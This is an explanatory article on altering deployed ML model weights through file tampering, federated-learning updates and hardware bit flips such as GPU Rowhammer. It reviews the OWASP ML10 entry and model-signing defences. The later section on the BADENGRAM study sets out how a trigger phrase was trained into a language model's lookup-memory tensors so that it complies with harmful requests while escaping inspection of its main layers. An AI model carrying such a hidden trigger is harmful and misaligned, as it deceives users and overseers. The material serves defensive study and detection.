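# Model poisoning and hardware fault injection: threats to the weights of deployed machine-learning systems

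## What a deployed model stores and how it can be altered

Model poisoning means manipulating a machine-learning model's stored numbers, called weights or parameters, so that the model misbehaves. One way to poison a model already in service is fault injection, which means deliberately causing a hardware error, such as a memory bit changing from 0 to 1. A neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple functions and repeats this over many layers. Engineers design the layers, and training then sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the outputs on a large body of examples come close to the desired ones. After that the weights usually stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones for every user's request.

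A reviewer can read an ordinary program's source code, but nobody can tell by looking at a single weight of 0.05 whether it should be 0.06. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, has about eight billion weights, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

### From the training run to the arithmetic unit

During training the weights change constantly, and anyone who controls the training machines can change them too. Some outsiders can also change them when training crosses organisational boundaries, according to *Development-time threats*, guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes advice on software security. In federated learning, for instance, many clients train local copies of the model and send their updates to a central server, and some of those clients may be malicious. Developers also merge fine-tuning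 modules from elsewhere, or hand a finished model to a service that converts it to another format.

When training ends, the developer saves the weights to a file. A common format is Safetensors, from Hugging Face, a company that runs a public repository of models. According to the format description on Docs.rs, the file contains a header with the name, number format, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page says the file has no executable content, so loading it cannot run hidden code, whereas loading a file in the older pickle format could. This does not prevent someone from changing the weights. Almost any pattern of bits is a valid weight, so an edited file can load just as smoothly as the original.

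The file then passes through repositories, download servers and disks, and anyone with write permission on one of them can replace it. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, an organisation that runs an externally sourced model is responsible for the file's integrity, while a customer of a hosted model depends on the supplier, who operates both the model and its servers.

Loading copies the weights from disk into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of the arithmetic. According to the notes on Docs.rs, this copy is always necessary on a GPU. The model then runs on the weights in GPU memory, while the file keeps its own set. An administrator of the host machine, or malicious code in the loading software, could alter the weights during the copy.

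GPU memory is DRAM, which holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away and needs regular refreshing. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes how data travels from DRAM to the processor cores. The data passes through a level-2 cache that serves the whole chip, then a smaller level-1 cache that serves a group of cores, and ends up in registers, where the arithmetic units read it. A read from DRAM takes around 300 nanoseconds, against about 20 from the nearest cache. The caches hold only a fraction of a large model, so the GPU has to fetch the weights from DRAM roughly once for every token (a word or part of a word) that a language model generates.

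How long an error lasts depends on where it occurs. Serving a model doesn't rewrite its weights, so a wrong value in DRAM affects every later answer until someone reloads the file. An error in a cache disappears when the cache discards that entry. A temporary error in an arithmetic unit spoils one result, but a unit with a permanent defect keeps producing wrong ones.

### Integrity, and what each kind of attack changes

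Security specialists distinguish three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the weights, integrity means that the weights are the ones the developer approved, and availability means that the model works when its users need it. Copying the weights without permission breaches confidentiality but doesn't change how the model runs. Altering a weight without approval breaches integrity, even if nobody notices a difference in the output. Tampering may also look like an availability problem, because a model that produces gibberish is useless, and OWASP counts unwanted behaviour meant to disrupt normal operations as a loss of availability. Theft can make tampering easier, because an attacker who knows the architecture and weights (a white-box attacker) can work out in advance which weights matter most. If the weights are public, the attacker doesn't need to steal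 them first.

The vocabulary for attacks is less settled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples, and model poisoning as control over the model and its parameters. It places both in the training stage and describes model poisoning as occurring mostly in federated learning and the supply chain. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* extends model poisoning to include changes an attacker makes to parameters in the live system. The wider usage fits the problem better, since the same change to a weight does the same harm whether it is made before or after release.

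An adversarial input is an image or text that closely resembles a normal one but that an attacker has adjusted so that the model answers it wrongly. The model's weights do not change. A hardware fault is a wrong value in memory or in a calculation, whether or not an attacker caused it. A deliberate fault that changes a stored weight is also model poisoning in the wider sense.

| | What changes | When | Do the weights in use match the approved copy? |
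|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training examples | Before or during training | Yes, because the developer approved the result |
| Model poisoning | Weights | In training, in the file or in the running system | No, unless the change came before approval |
| Adversarial input | One input | While the model serves users | Yes |
| Hardware fault | A bit in memory or a computed result | Any time the hardware runs | No if the fault hits a stored weight, yes if it hits only a calculation |

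As the last column shows, no method that compares weights with a reference copy can detect data poisoning.

### One flipped bit in three number formats

A flipped bit can be trivial or ruinous, depending on how the computer writes the number down. FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format, is scientific notation in binary. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent $e$ and ten give the fraction $m$, and the value is

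$$(-1)^s \times 1.m \times 2^{e-15}.$$

A weight of 0.05 equals $1.6 \times 2^{-5}$ and has a stored exponent of 10, or 01010 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the stored exponent to 11010, or 26, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$ to $1.6 \times 2^{11}$, about 3,277.

BF16 also uses 16 bits but gives eight to the exponent and seven to the fraction. It covers the same range as the 32-bit format FP32 with less precision, so it is common in both training and serving. The exponent offset is 127 instead of 15, so 0.05 has a stored exponent of 122, or 01111010. The same flip of the top exponent bit changes this to 250 and multiplies the weight by $2^{128}$, to about $1.7 \times 10^{37}$. It turns a weight of exactly 1 into infinity, which is encoded with an exponent of all ones. *TFL* (2026), a paper on bit-flip attacks against language models, mentions this outcome as a cause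 of computation errors.

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for flips in the exponent. If the exponent bits are numbered from zero at the low end, flipping bit $p$ multiplies the value by $2^{2^p}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Division moves the weight towards zero, so the error cannot exceed the weight's original size. Multiplication is more dangerous because its error has no comparable limit. In both FP16 and BF16, every weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, and most trained weights are far smaller than 2, so flipping that bit nearly always causes the more dangerous change.

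*TrainSDC* (2026) uses the asymmetry to protect training. It scales up the gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, until the vulnerable exponent bits are already ones, so a flip shrinks the value rather than enlarging it.

Flips in the other bits change a weight far less. Ko and colleagues derive that a sign flip changes the weight by twice its magnitude, and a flip in the fraction changes it by at most half its magnitude.

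In experiments, flipping the top exponent bit reduces accuracy more than flipping a fraction bit, as expected from the arithmetic. When Lin and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of one FP16 weight in ResNet50, an image classifier, the share of images it labelled correctly fell from 80.26% to under 0.1% in the worst of 50 attempts. Flips in the fraction lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected errors into a language model's calculations and left its stored weights unchanged. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a flip in the top exponent bit left the model Phi at 62.79% accuracy, while flips elsewhere left it between 80.46% and 92.89%. The damage was smaller than in ResNet50, plausibly because a wrong weight affects every calculation that uses it, while a passing error enters only one.

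INT8 instead stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which a shared scale factor converts back to a real value. The number 3 is stored as 00000011. Flipping the top bit, which counts for −128, gives 10000011, or −125. With a scale of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.03 to −1.25. This is a large error for one weight, but no single flip can cause a larger one at that scale, because the top bit has the largest place value. More generally, *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) notes that integer errors add to a value, while floating-point exponent errors multiply it.

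The scale factor, however, is often a floating-point number, and a bit flip in its exponent rescales every weight that shares it. Bounded errors can also do serious damage. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack in which 13 well-chosen flips ruined an image classifier whose weights had been quantised, or rounded to a low-precision format of this kind.

### Who, or what, changes the weights

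A supplier or insider who can write to the model file has the most freedom. They can alter any number of weights by any amount, retrain the model in private and test the result before releasing it, all without hardware skills.

A tenant who runs code on the same GPU has much less access. Cloud operators sometimes let several customers take turns on one chip, and the tenant in Lin and colleagues' scenario has only an ordinary user's privileges and no permission to write to the victim's memory. The tenant uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory row by rapidly and repeatedly accessing the rows next to it. Lin and colleagues obtained eight flips across the four memory banks they attacked, and the chip's physical weaknesses determined where the flips occurred. They assumed that error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let hardware detect and repair some memory errors, was off.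 That assumption is plausible, since *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers offered GPUs of this type with ECC disabled by default. *GPUThor* (2026) targets GPUs with ECC enabled.

Someone who holds the device can attack it physically. This threatens phones, cars, cameras and industrial controllers more than guarded data centres. Rahaman and colleagues list electromagnetic pulses, lasers and disturbances of the supply voltage or clock signal as means of attack. Their threat model includes weights in both the chip's own memory and external DRAM.

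The remaining source of corruption is hardware failure, which can happen without an attacker. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists radiation, ageing components and manufacturing defects among the causes. Hardware reports some of these errors. Ko and colleagues describe a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,384 GPUs, in which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the work 72 times, about once every 18 hours. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) covers errors that produce incorrect results "without any hardware indication". These don't interrupt the run, so they can't be counted the same way. If a random flip is equally likely to hit any bit of a 16-bit floating-point weight, it has a one in sixteen chance of hitting the top exponent bit, whereas an attacker will try to hit that bit every time.

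These sources also differ in when they can alter the weights. OWASP advises developers to record checksums (short values computed from the data, which change if the data changes) of the approved weights after training, and to compare them before deployment and at each update. That can expose a supplier or insider who edits the file after the developer recorded the checksum. The tenant, the person with the laser and the ageing memory chip can all alter the weights later, in the copy that is already running. Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SILK*, make the same point about a hardware root of trust, a protected component that can authenticate a model as it loads. The chip keeps fetching weights from external memory afterwards, and they can change between the check and the use. The running model can therefore change after passing every test while the file on disk still matches its checksum,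 so evidence of the change has to come from the memory itself or from the model's behaviour.

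## What the OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 says about model integrity

Developers looking for advice on altered weights are likely to find the OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10, whose last entry, ML10, covers model poisoning. The entry is just over a page long and recommends three countermeasures. Only one of them can reveal that a weight has changed, and the entry doesn't mention checking a model while it serves users.

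### A draft since 2023

OWASP relies almost entirely on volunteers, including its board, and is best known for its list of ten common security risks in web applications. An archived OWASP wiki page contains an early plan for a list of the top five machine-learning risks. Sagar Bhure and Shain Singh later contributed the first version of the present list, according to an early OWASP readme for the project. Draft v0.3, released in 2023, lists Bhure, Singh and Rob van der Veer as lead authors.

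According to its readme, the project aims to produce a "standard awareness document" for developers and security practitioners. Such a document tells people which risks exist, whereas a control standard sets requirements that an auditor can test. The readme also carries OWASP's Incubator label, which marks early-stage projects.

By July 2026, three years after v0.3, OWASP had neither finished the list nor withdrawn it. Its project page still described the list as a draft under frequent modification, and its project directory had included the list in April. A Japanese translation of the OWASP leaders' page, as it stood in May, names Singh, Bhure and Ben Kereopa-Yorke.

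Other organisations cite the OWASP list anyway. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, cites the 2023 list in the *model poisoning* entry of its guidance. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, links its AI governance framework to the list, but its *OWASP ML Security Top 10* page includes only four of the ten entries. The page omits ML10, even though the example in ML10 involves a bank.

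### Seven of the ten entries concern integrity

The draft doesn't assign its entries to stages of a model's life, but the definitions and scenarios usually imply one.

| Entry | What the attacker changes | Stage | Is integrity at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML01 Input Manipulation | One input | Serving | Yes, that of the answer |
| ML02 Data Poisoning | Training examples | Before or during training | Yes, that of the data and so of what the model learns |
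| ML03 Model Inversion | Nothing | Serving | No, information leaks |
| ML04 Membership Inference | Nothing, in the draft's scenario | Serving | No, information leaks |
| ML05 Model Theft | Nothing | Storage or serving | No, the weights leak |
| ML06 AI Supply Chain | A library, model or dataset from outside | Before deployment | Yes, that of the component |
| ML07 Transfer Learning | A model on which the victim builds | Pre-training or fine-tuning | Yes, that of the weights |
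| ML08 Model Skewing | The mix of training data, through feedback | Retraining | Yes, that of the data and so of what the model learns |
| ML09 Output Integrity | The output on its way to the user | After the model has answered | Yes, that of the answer |
| ML10 Model Poisoning | The weights | Any | Yes, that of the weights |

The draft's definition of membership inference (ML04) has the attacker manipulating the training data, which looks like a drafting error. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and the draft's own scenario describes it that way.

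### Where ML10 ends and its neighbours begin

ML10 defines model poisoning as an attacker's manipulation of the model's parameters to make it behave in an undesirable way. Read literally, this definition also covers data poisoning (ML02), since poisoned training data changes the parameters too. The workable distinction is whether the attacker changes the weights directly or leaves that to the training process. The distinction matters because a developer can repair a direct edit by restoring a clean copy of the model, if one exists, whereas a model trained on poisoned data has no clean copy, so someone has to find the bad examples and train again.

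ML08 is a special case of data poisoning in which the attacker shifts the overall mix of examples. In the draft's scenario, a lender regularly retrains a credit model on feedback, and a loan applicant submits false records of the lender approving high-risk applicants in the past. The lender's own training run then produces the skewed weights, so a checksum taken afterwards matches them and doesn't reveal the attack.

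ML07 concerns a model that someone else trained and the victim adapts. In OWASP's scenario, a security firm's face recognition system inherits what an attacker's model learned from manipulated images, so it accepts the attacker as a legitimate user. If an attacker edits the weights of a public model and a company then fine-tunes that model, the attack belongs under both ML07 and ML10.

Supply chain attacks (ML06) are defined by how the tampered component reaches the victim. The draft's example is a modified copy of a common package such as NumPy, but the definition also covers replacing a model. An edited weights file on a public repository therefore falls under both ML06, because it arrives through the supply chain, and ML10, because its parameters have been altered. The first control listed under ML06 is to verify digital signatures on packages, which can also be done for model files.

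ML09 covers attacks that change a model's output without changing its weights. For example, an attacker could intercept a hospital model's diagnosis and alter it before the doctor sees it. The effect on the patient is the same as if the model had been poisoned, but the defences differ. A signature on the output shows that nobody changed it after the model produced it, but a wrong diagnosis caused by corrupted weights would also have a valid signature.

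This leaves ML10 to cover direct changes to weights, made at any time and by any route. If an attacker flips a memory bit in a running model, the attack fits ML10 and none of the other nine entries. Because ML10's definition requires an attacker, no entry covers a bit that flips because the chip is old. This omission is odd, since the project's stated scope includes non-adversarial scenarios, for which it gives the example of "security hygiene" in machine-learning operations.

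### The cheque that says 5

The entry used to be called "Neural Net Reprogramming". Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023) lists it under that name, and the current scenario still contains the word "reprogrammed". The new name is better, if only because it also covers models that aren't neural networks.

In the scenario, a bank uses a model to read handwritten characters on cheques. An attacker either alters images in the training set or modifies the parameters directly, so that the model reads "5" as "2". The attacker then feeds forged cheques into the clearing process and the bank loses money. Altering the training images is data poisoning, which the draft already covers under ML02.

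The fraud isn't very well worked out. A model that reads digits doesn't check whether a cheque is genuine, so a misread digit wouldn't make a forgery valid. It would make a cheque for 500 clear for 200, which helps the person who wrote the cheque and hurts the person who deposits it.

The attack would also be easy to notice. If all ten digits are equally common and the model misreads every 5, its accuracy drops by about ten percentage points, which a test on a few hundred cheques with known amounts would expose. ML02 lists this kind of validation on separate data among its controls, but ML10 doesn't. A competent attacker would plant a backdoor, so that the model misreads only cheques with a particular mark and passes the bank's test. The draft doesn't discuss this variant under ML10.

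### What the scores are worth

ML10's table of risk scores includes 5 for exploitability ("Easy"), 3 for detectability ("Moderate") and 3 for "Technical" ("Moderate"). It also includes a score of 4 each for how specific the risk is to the machine-learning application and to machine-learning operations.

Supply chain attacks have a detectability score of 5, labelled "Easy", and transfer learning attacks have a 1, labelled "Difficult", so a higher score means an attack is easier to detect. The meaning of the "Technical" score is less clear. Its place in the impact column suggests that it measures how bad the consequences are, but the 5 for input manipulation is labelled "Difficult", with a note that the attack requires knowledge of deep learning. The 3 for model poisoning could therefore mean moderate harm or a moderately hard attack.

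ML10's five numbers are identical to ML09's, although changing a model's weights and changing a message in transit are very different attacks. The draft doesn't explain how the numbers were chosen. It warns that each table is only a sample based on the scenario, and that the actual risk depends on the system.

I would take that warning seriously. A rating of "Easy" is about right for an insider at the bank who can overwrite the model file, but much too high for the cloud tenant in Lin and colleagues' experiments, who could not choose which bits would flip. Detectability varies just as much between an edited file and a changed weight in GPU memory. I would not use these scores to rank ML10 against the other risks, because a single score can't describe both attackers.

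### The three controls against a changed weight

The first control is regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises. In the L2 form the total becomes

$$L(w) + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2,$$

where $L$ measures the model's errors on the training examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step then pulls every weight a little towards zero. The L1 form penalises absolute values instead of squares and tends to push many weights all the way to zero.

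Regularisation discourages a model from fitting a few odd examples too closely, so it may reduce the effect of a small batch of falsified cheque images. That is probably why the entry includes it. It does not protect against later changes to the weights, including an attacker's edits to the model file, because the penalty applies only during training.

Smaller weights offer little protection against bit flips. If regularisation reduces a weight from 0.05 to 0.005, flipping the top exponent bit in FP16 still multiplies it by 65,536, giving about 328. If the neighbouring weights have shrunk by the same factor, the corrupted one is as far out of proportion as before. In both FP16 and BF16, the same flip turns a weight of exactly zero into 2. For any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude, it produces a value of at least 2 in magnitude, however strong the regularisation was.

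The case for regularisation is slightly stronger in INT8. The scale factor usually depends on the largest weight in a group, and flipping the top bit moves a weight by 128 steps, roughly the size of that largest weight. If the penalty has shrunk the largest weights, the worst single flip causes a smaller error, though one still about as large as the largest weight in the group.

The second control is robust model design, including the choice of activation functions, the simple functions that a network applies to its sums. Some of them have an upper limit. If an input of 1 is multiplied by the corrupted weight of 328, a function capped at 6 outputs 6 instead of 328. This can keep one extreme value from overwhelming later layers, but the weight stays wrong and nobody is alerted to the change. The cap also doesn't stop an attacker who keeps every value in the normal range, and values in that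 range can still make a model read 5 as 2.

Cryptographic techniques, the third control, are the only ones of the three that can reveal a change. The entry doesn't specify which techniques it means, and they serve different purposes. Encrypting the stored file keeps outsiders from reading it, but doesn't protect the weights in memory, which have to be decrypted for the processor to use them. A checksum, a MAC or a digital signature lets the owner check whether the weights differ from the approved version. A good cryptographic checksum detects changes of any size, whether a weight moved from 0.0500 to 0.0501 or jumped to 3,277.

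The entry's claim that cryptography prevents unauthorised manipulation is too strong when applied to model weights. A checksum doesn't stop anyone from changing a weight, and it reveals the change only if someone recomputes it on the copy in use and compares it with a trustworthy reference. ML10 lists malicious insiders at the developer among its threat actors, and an insider who alters the weights before the developer signs them will get a valid signature.

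### What the entry leaves out

ML10 does not mention hardware faults or checking the weights at run time. Its three recommendations also omit the simpler measures of access control and monitoring, although its risk table lists insufficient access controls and inadequate monitoring and logging as weaknesses. Both measures appear under other entries. ML08 also recommends checksums, but for the feedback data used in retraining.

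The advice on model theft includes regular backups, so that the owner can recover the model. Backups do little against theft, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place. They would be very useful against model poisoning (ML10), where the owner could compare the deployed model with a clean copy and restore it from that copy if it had been altered.

The OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 is a draft awareness list, not a control standard. It covers ten risks for a general audience, so it can't be expected to specify how often a server must verify its memory or to discuss every way of changing a parameter. Its definition of model poisoning is broad enough to cover any deliberate parameter change, including one made through a hardware fault. A security team that starts from this definition and asks who could change its weights, and when, will eventually consider the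 hardware.

This defence works better for the missing hardware detail than for the choice of controls, because two of the three controls don't address the act that the definition describes. A team that treated them as a checklist could train with an L2 penalty, cap its activations and encrypt the file, and still be unable to detect a changed weight in a running model.

### How other guidance classifies the same threat

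OWASP's AI Exchange, a separate and larger body of guidance, comes closest to covering the whole problem. It has Flagship status, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*. According to an older OWASP page, the Exchange sorts threats by where and how an attack takes place rather than by its impact, so the same harm can appear in several places. The same page describes the Exchange as a source of material for both the machine-learning list and OWASP's list for large language models.

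Classifying attacks by where they occur works fairly well for altered weights. OWASP's *Development-time threats* distinguishes data poisoning, model poisoning in the development environment, and model poisoning in the supply chain. The Exchange also covers model poisoning at run time, and its advice on checksums is more concrete than anything in ML10. It has sometimes used terms loosely, as in a May 2024 copy of the development chapter, which used "poisoning" for manipulation of data, code, configuration and parameters.

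NIST's 2025 taxonomy groups attacks first by their aim. According to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, it treats poisoning as a separate category alongside evasion and privacy attacks. NIST places model poisoning in the training stage, so an attack that changes a weight in GPU memory six months after release fits that category poorly, even though it gives the attacker the control over parameters that NIST describes.

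MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A Japanese translation of OWASP's *LLM04:2025* entry preserves a cross-reference to ATLAS technique AML.T0018 under the name "Backdoor ML Model". That name fits a planted trigger better than a flipped bit that only ruins a model's accuracy. The translation also cross-references ML07 from OWASP's machine-learning list.

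OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* says less about models than its title suggests. Its opening definition covers only data. It then warns about files in shared repositories that run malicious code when loaded, and about backdoors that leave behaviour unchanged until a trigger appears. Most of its ten preventive measures concern data, such as tracking where data came from and vetting data vendors. It recommends monitoring for anomalous outputs but does not recommend comparing the weights with an approved copy.

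OWASP published a third edition of the language-model list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Poisoning dropped one place to LLM05, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the entry now includes the subversion of fine-tuning. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security training company, describes the entry as covering corrupted data or model artifacts, where the harmful behaviour is built into the model rather than injected at run time. The guide adds that such a model can't be patched, so its owner has to revalidate the data, retrain the model or replace it. By contrast, reloading the model from an intact file is usually enough to fix a flipped bit in memory.

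The 2026 list's supply chain entry, LLM04, partly covers tampering with a finished model. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, that entry includes altering or replacing models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour).

| Guidance | Heading | An edited model file | A weight changed in the running system |
|---|---|---|---|
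| OWASP machine-learning list, 2023 draft | ML10, with overlap in ML06 | Covered | Covered by the definition, without a specific control |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Model poisoning, in development, supply chain and run-time forms | Covered | Covered |
| OWASP language-model list, 2026 | LLM04 and LLM05 | Covered | No obvious place |
| MITRE ATLAS, as OWASP cited it in 2025 | Backdoor ML Model | Covered if it plants a backdoor | Uncertain from the name |
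| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Model poisoning | Covered as a supply chain attack | Outside the training stage |

For the 2026 edition, OWASP also checked its members' votes against real incidents. According to Invicti, it used 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and this data counted for a quarter of the final ranking. This is a sensible check on expert opinion, but it reveals little about silent changes to weights, because a case can reach a database only after someone notices that a model is corrupted and traces the cause to its weights. OWASP accepts a similar limitation for prompt injection, where it attributes the low count to companies' efforts to stop such attacks.

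The new edition also collects its references to other frameworks in one appendix. OWASP (2026) mentions NIST and MITRE ATLAS among them, and Invicti lists all nine. Invicti's list includes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI, but not the NIST taxonomy that defines model poisoning. The Machine Learning Security Top 10 isn't on the list either, so a team that starts with OWASP's newest list will find no reference to ML10 in that appendix.

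## Tampering with the model file, and what signatures and attestation catch

An attacker can change a model's weights through software without knowing anything about memory chips. A participant in a shared training run can send in a malicious update, anyone can download an open model and edit it, and someone with write access to a server can replace the model file. Digital signatures catch many of these changes, provided the publisher signed a sound model and the user checks the signature against the right key.

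### One bad update in a shared training run

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one model without pooling their data. As OWASP notes, the training data can stay with these clients, which return only their trained copies of the model to the central server. The server therefore can't check what a client trained on.

Suppose $n$ clients send changes $u_1, \dots, u_n$ to the weights $w$, and the server takes the average:

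$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i.$$

With 100 clients, averaging shrinks any one client's change to a hundredth of its size. An attacker can cancel this by multiplying the malicious change by 100 before sending it. If the honest changes are small, as they tend to be late in training, the new shared model will be very close to the one the attacker wanted.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed in experiments that one attacker taking part in a single round could bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. A server can make multiplying the update useless by shrinking or rejecting unusually large updates, but the attacker can still send smaller changes over many rounds or control more clients. A signature doesn't catch this attack because the operator signs the shared model after the bad update has become part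 of it.

### Editing a finished model

An attacker can also take a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), change some of the weights and publish the result. Researchers did this in 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* They altered a popular open model to spread targeted misinformation and uploaded it to a public hub, where it looked legitimate and passed normal tests. The article describes this as a backdoor "in the wild", which slightly overstates the case because researchers planted it, although the hub did host the file.

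In a much more detailed case from September 2026, described in *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters, by changing 0.019% of them. BadEdit, a 2024 attack they cite as a precedent, edited selected weights in the main body of a language model. BadEngram instead alters a built-in lookup memory, a newer kind of component, and leaves the main body unchanged.

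In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next this memory is a table of about 51 billion learned numbers. A fixed formula turns the last few tokens of the text into row addresses, and the model fetches those rows. Fogel and colleagues give the equations for Engram, a similar design from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If $e$ is the fetched content and $h$ is the model's current internal state, a list of $d$ numbers, then

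$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(W_k e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad v = \alpha\, W_v e.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, so $\alpha$ acts as a gate that controls how strongly the memory influences the model. The model mixes the gated content $v$ with content from nearby tokens and adds the result to its state. Qwen's version has four gates instead of one.

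The attack changed six tensors (blocks of weights) that lie between the table and the rest of the model.

| Tensor | Weights | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Key projection | 26,214,400 | Gate: turns fetched content into the keys that the model compares with its state |
| Key normalisation | 10,240 | Gate: rescales the keys |
| Query normalisation | 10,240 | Gate: rescales the state before the comparison |
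| Value projection | 6,553,600 | Content: turns fetched rows into what the model adds to its state |
| Short convolution | 40,960 | Content: mixes it across neighbouring tokens |
| Convolution normalisation | 10,240 | Content: rescales it for the convolution |

Fogel and colleagues trained these tensors to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, and to keep the gates almost closed otherwise. Each version took a few hours to train on a single GPU.

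They tested the edited model on harmful requests from two public collections, each wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, which is text meant to keep a model from refusing. On 115 requests from HarmBench, the edited model gave usable harmful answers to 47.8% with the trigger and 0.9% without it. The original model's rates were 3.5% and 1.7%. A second version, trained and tested on AdvBench, reached 64.0% on 50 requests with the trigger and zero without it. These figures exclude answers in which the model agreed to help but gave nothing useful. Including them would raise the 64.0% to 84%.

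The backdoor failed on roughly a third to a half of the requests, and its strength varied between runs. A different trigger phrase reached 67.0% on HarmBench. The evidence that ordinary use is unaffected is weaker. The edited model answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original. That difference could easily be due to chance, but 100 short questions are a poor test of long conversations or programming.

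In a separate test on a small Engram model with 14.2 million parameters, closing the gates while the model read the trigger cut the attack success rate from 96.6% to 0.32%. But the harmful behaviour came mainly from the altered content. The success rate was still 95.1% with the original gates and altered content, compared with 8.9% with altered gates and the original content. Fogel and colleagues did not repeat this analysis on Qwen.

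The attack on Qwen did not change any row of the 51-billion-number table or any of the main model's 48 layers, so an inspector who checked both would find nothing wrong.

### A different file in the same place

Replacing a file takes less skill than editing one, because an attacker needs only write access to the repository or server. Lookup memories may give attackers another opportunity, because Engram's designers propose distributing the table separately from the main checkpoint. Fogel and colleagues argue that companies may keep such tables in cloud storage with weaker access controls, since staff expect to update them often. Their concern is plausible, but it isn't based on an observed attack, and they didn't test it on a production system.

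An encrypted connection protects a model only until the file arrives, as Sharif points out in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), companies that download open models rarely record how they alter them afterwards, and many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance of where a model came from.

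The Cisco toolkit checks whether two models have a common origin. It first compares their architecture, and classifies models with identical specifications as related without reading the weights. If the result is unclear, it compares features of the weights that survive fine-tuning. This can reveal that a supposedly new model is a copy of an old one. The toolkit would be the wrong tool for detecting BadEngram, because the edited file has the same architecture as the original and is descended from it. To detect an edit of that size, the user has to compare the exact bytes.

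### From a hash to a signature

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) provides a way to do this. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that comes down to four steps:

1. **Hash each file.** The publisher runs every file through a cryptographic checksum function such as SHA-256, which turns any amount of data into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.
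2. **List the hashes in a manifest.** As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, each entry pairs a file's path with its hash. The manifest covers configuration files and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) as well as the weights.
3. **Sign the manifest.** The publisher uses a private key to produce a digital signature and stores it in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
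4. **Verify before loading.** The user checks the signature with the publisher's public key, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Signing the whole manifest also prevents an attacker from combining the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another. If the publisher signed each file separately, every signature in that combination would still be valid.

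The user also needs a trustworthy way to obtain the public key. OMS supports company certificates, self-signed certificates, plain keys and Sigstore, a signing service that creates keys when signing. With Sigstore, the user specifies whose identity the signature should carry. NVIDIA tells users to download its certificate from the same catalogue that supplies the models, so an attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A user who had kept the certificate from an earlier download could detect the switch by comparing the two certificates.

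Fogel and colleagues built a similar verifier for the Qwen model. Its signed manifest contains a hash for each shard (one of the files that make up a large checkpoint) and for any memory table distributed separately. The verifier rejects the model before loading if any file is missing, added or altered. It accepted the original checkpoint and rejected the edited one, and the researchers report that it flagged exactly the six altered tensors.

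A shard's hash can't identify which tensors changed, because a shard holds many tensors and a change to any of them produces a mismatch for the whole file. Identifying them requires a hash for each tensor or a clean copy for comparison. Fogel and colleagues describe the manifest only at the level of shards, but they also compared the clean and edited files tensor by tensor and found the same six tensors. Shard hashes are enough for deciding whether to load a model, but knowing which tensors changed helps an investigator work out what the attacker was trying to do.

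OMS is in use but still new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software library in April 2025, and the specification followed in June. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it too.

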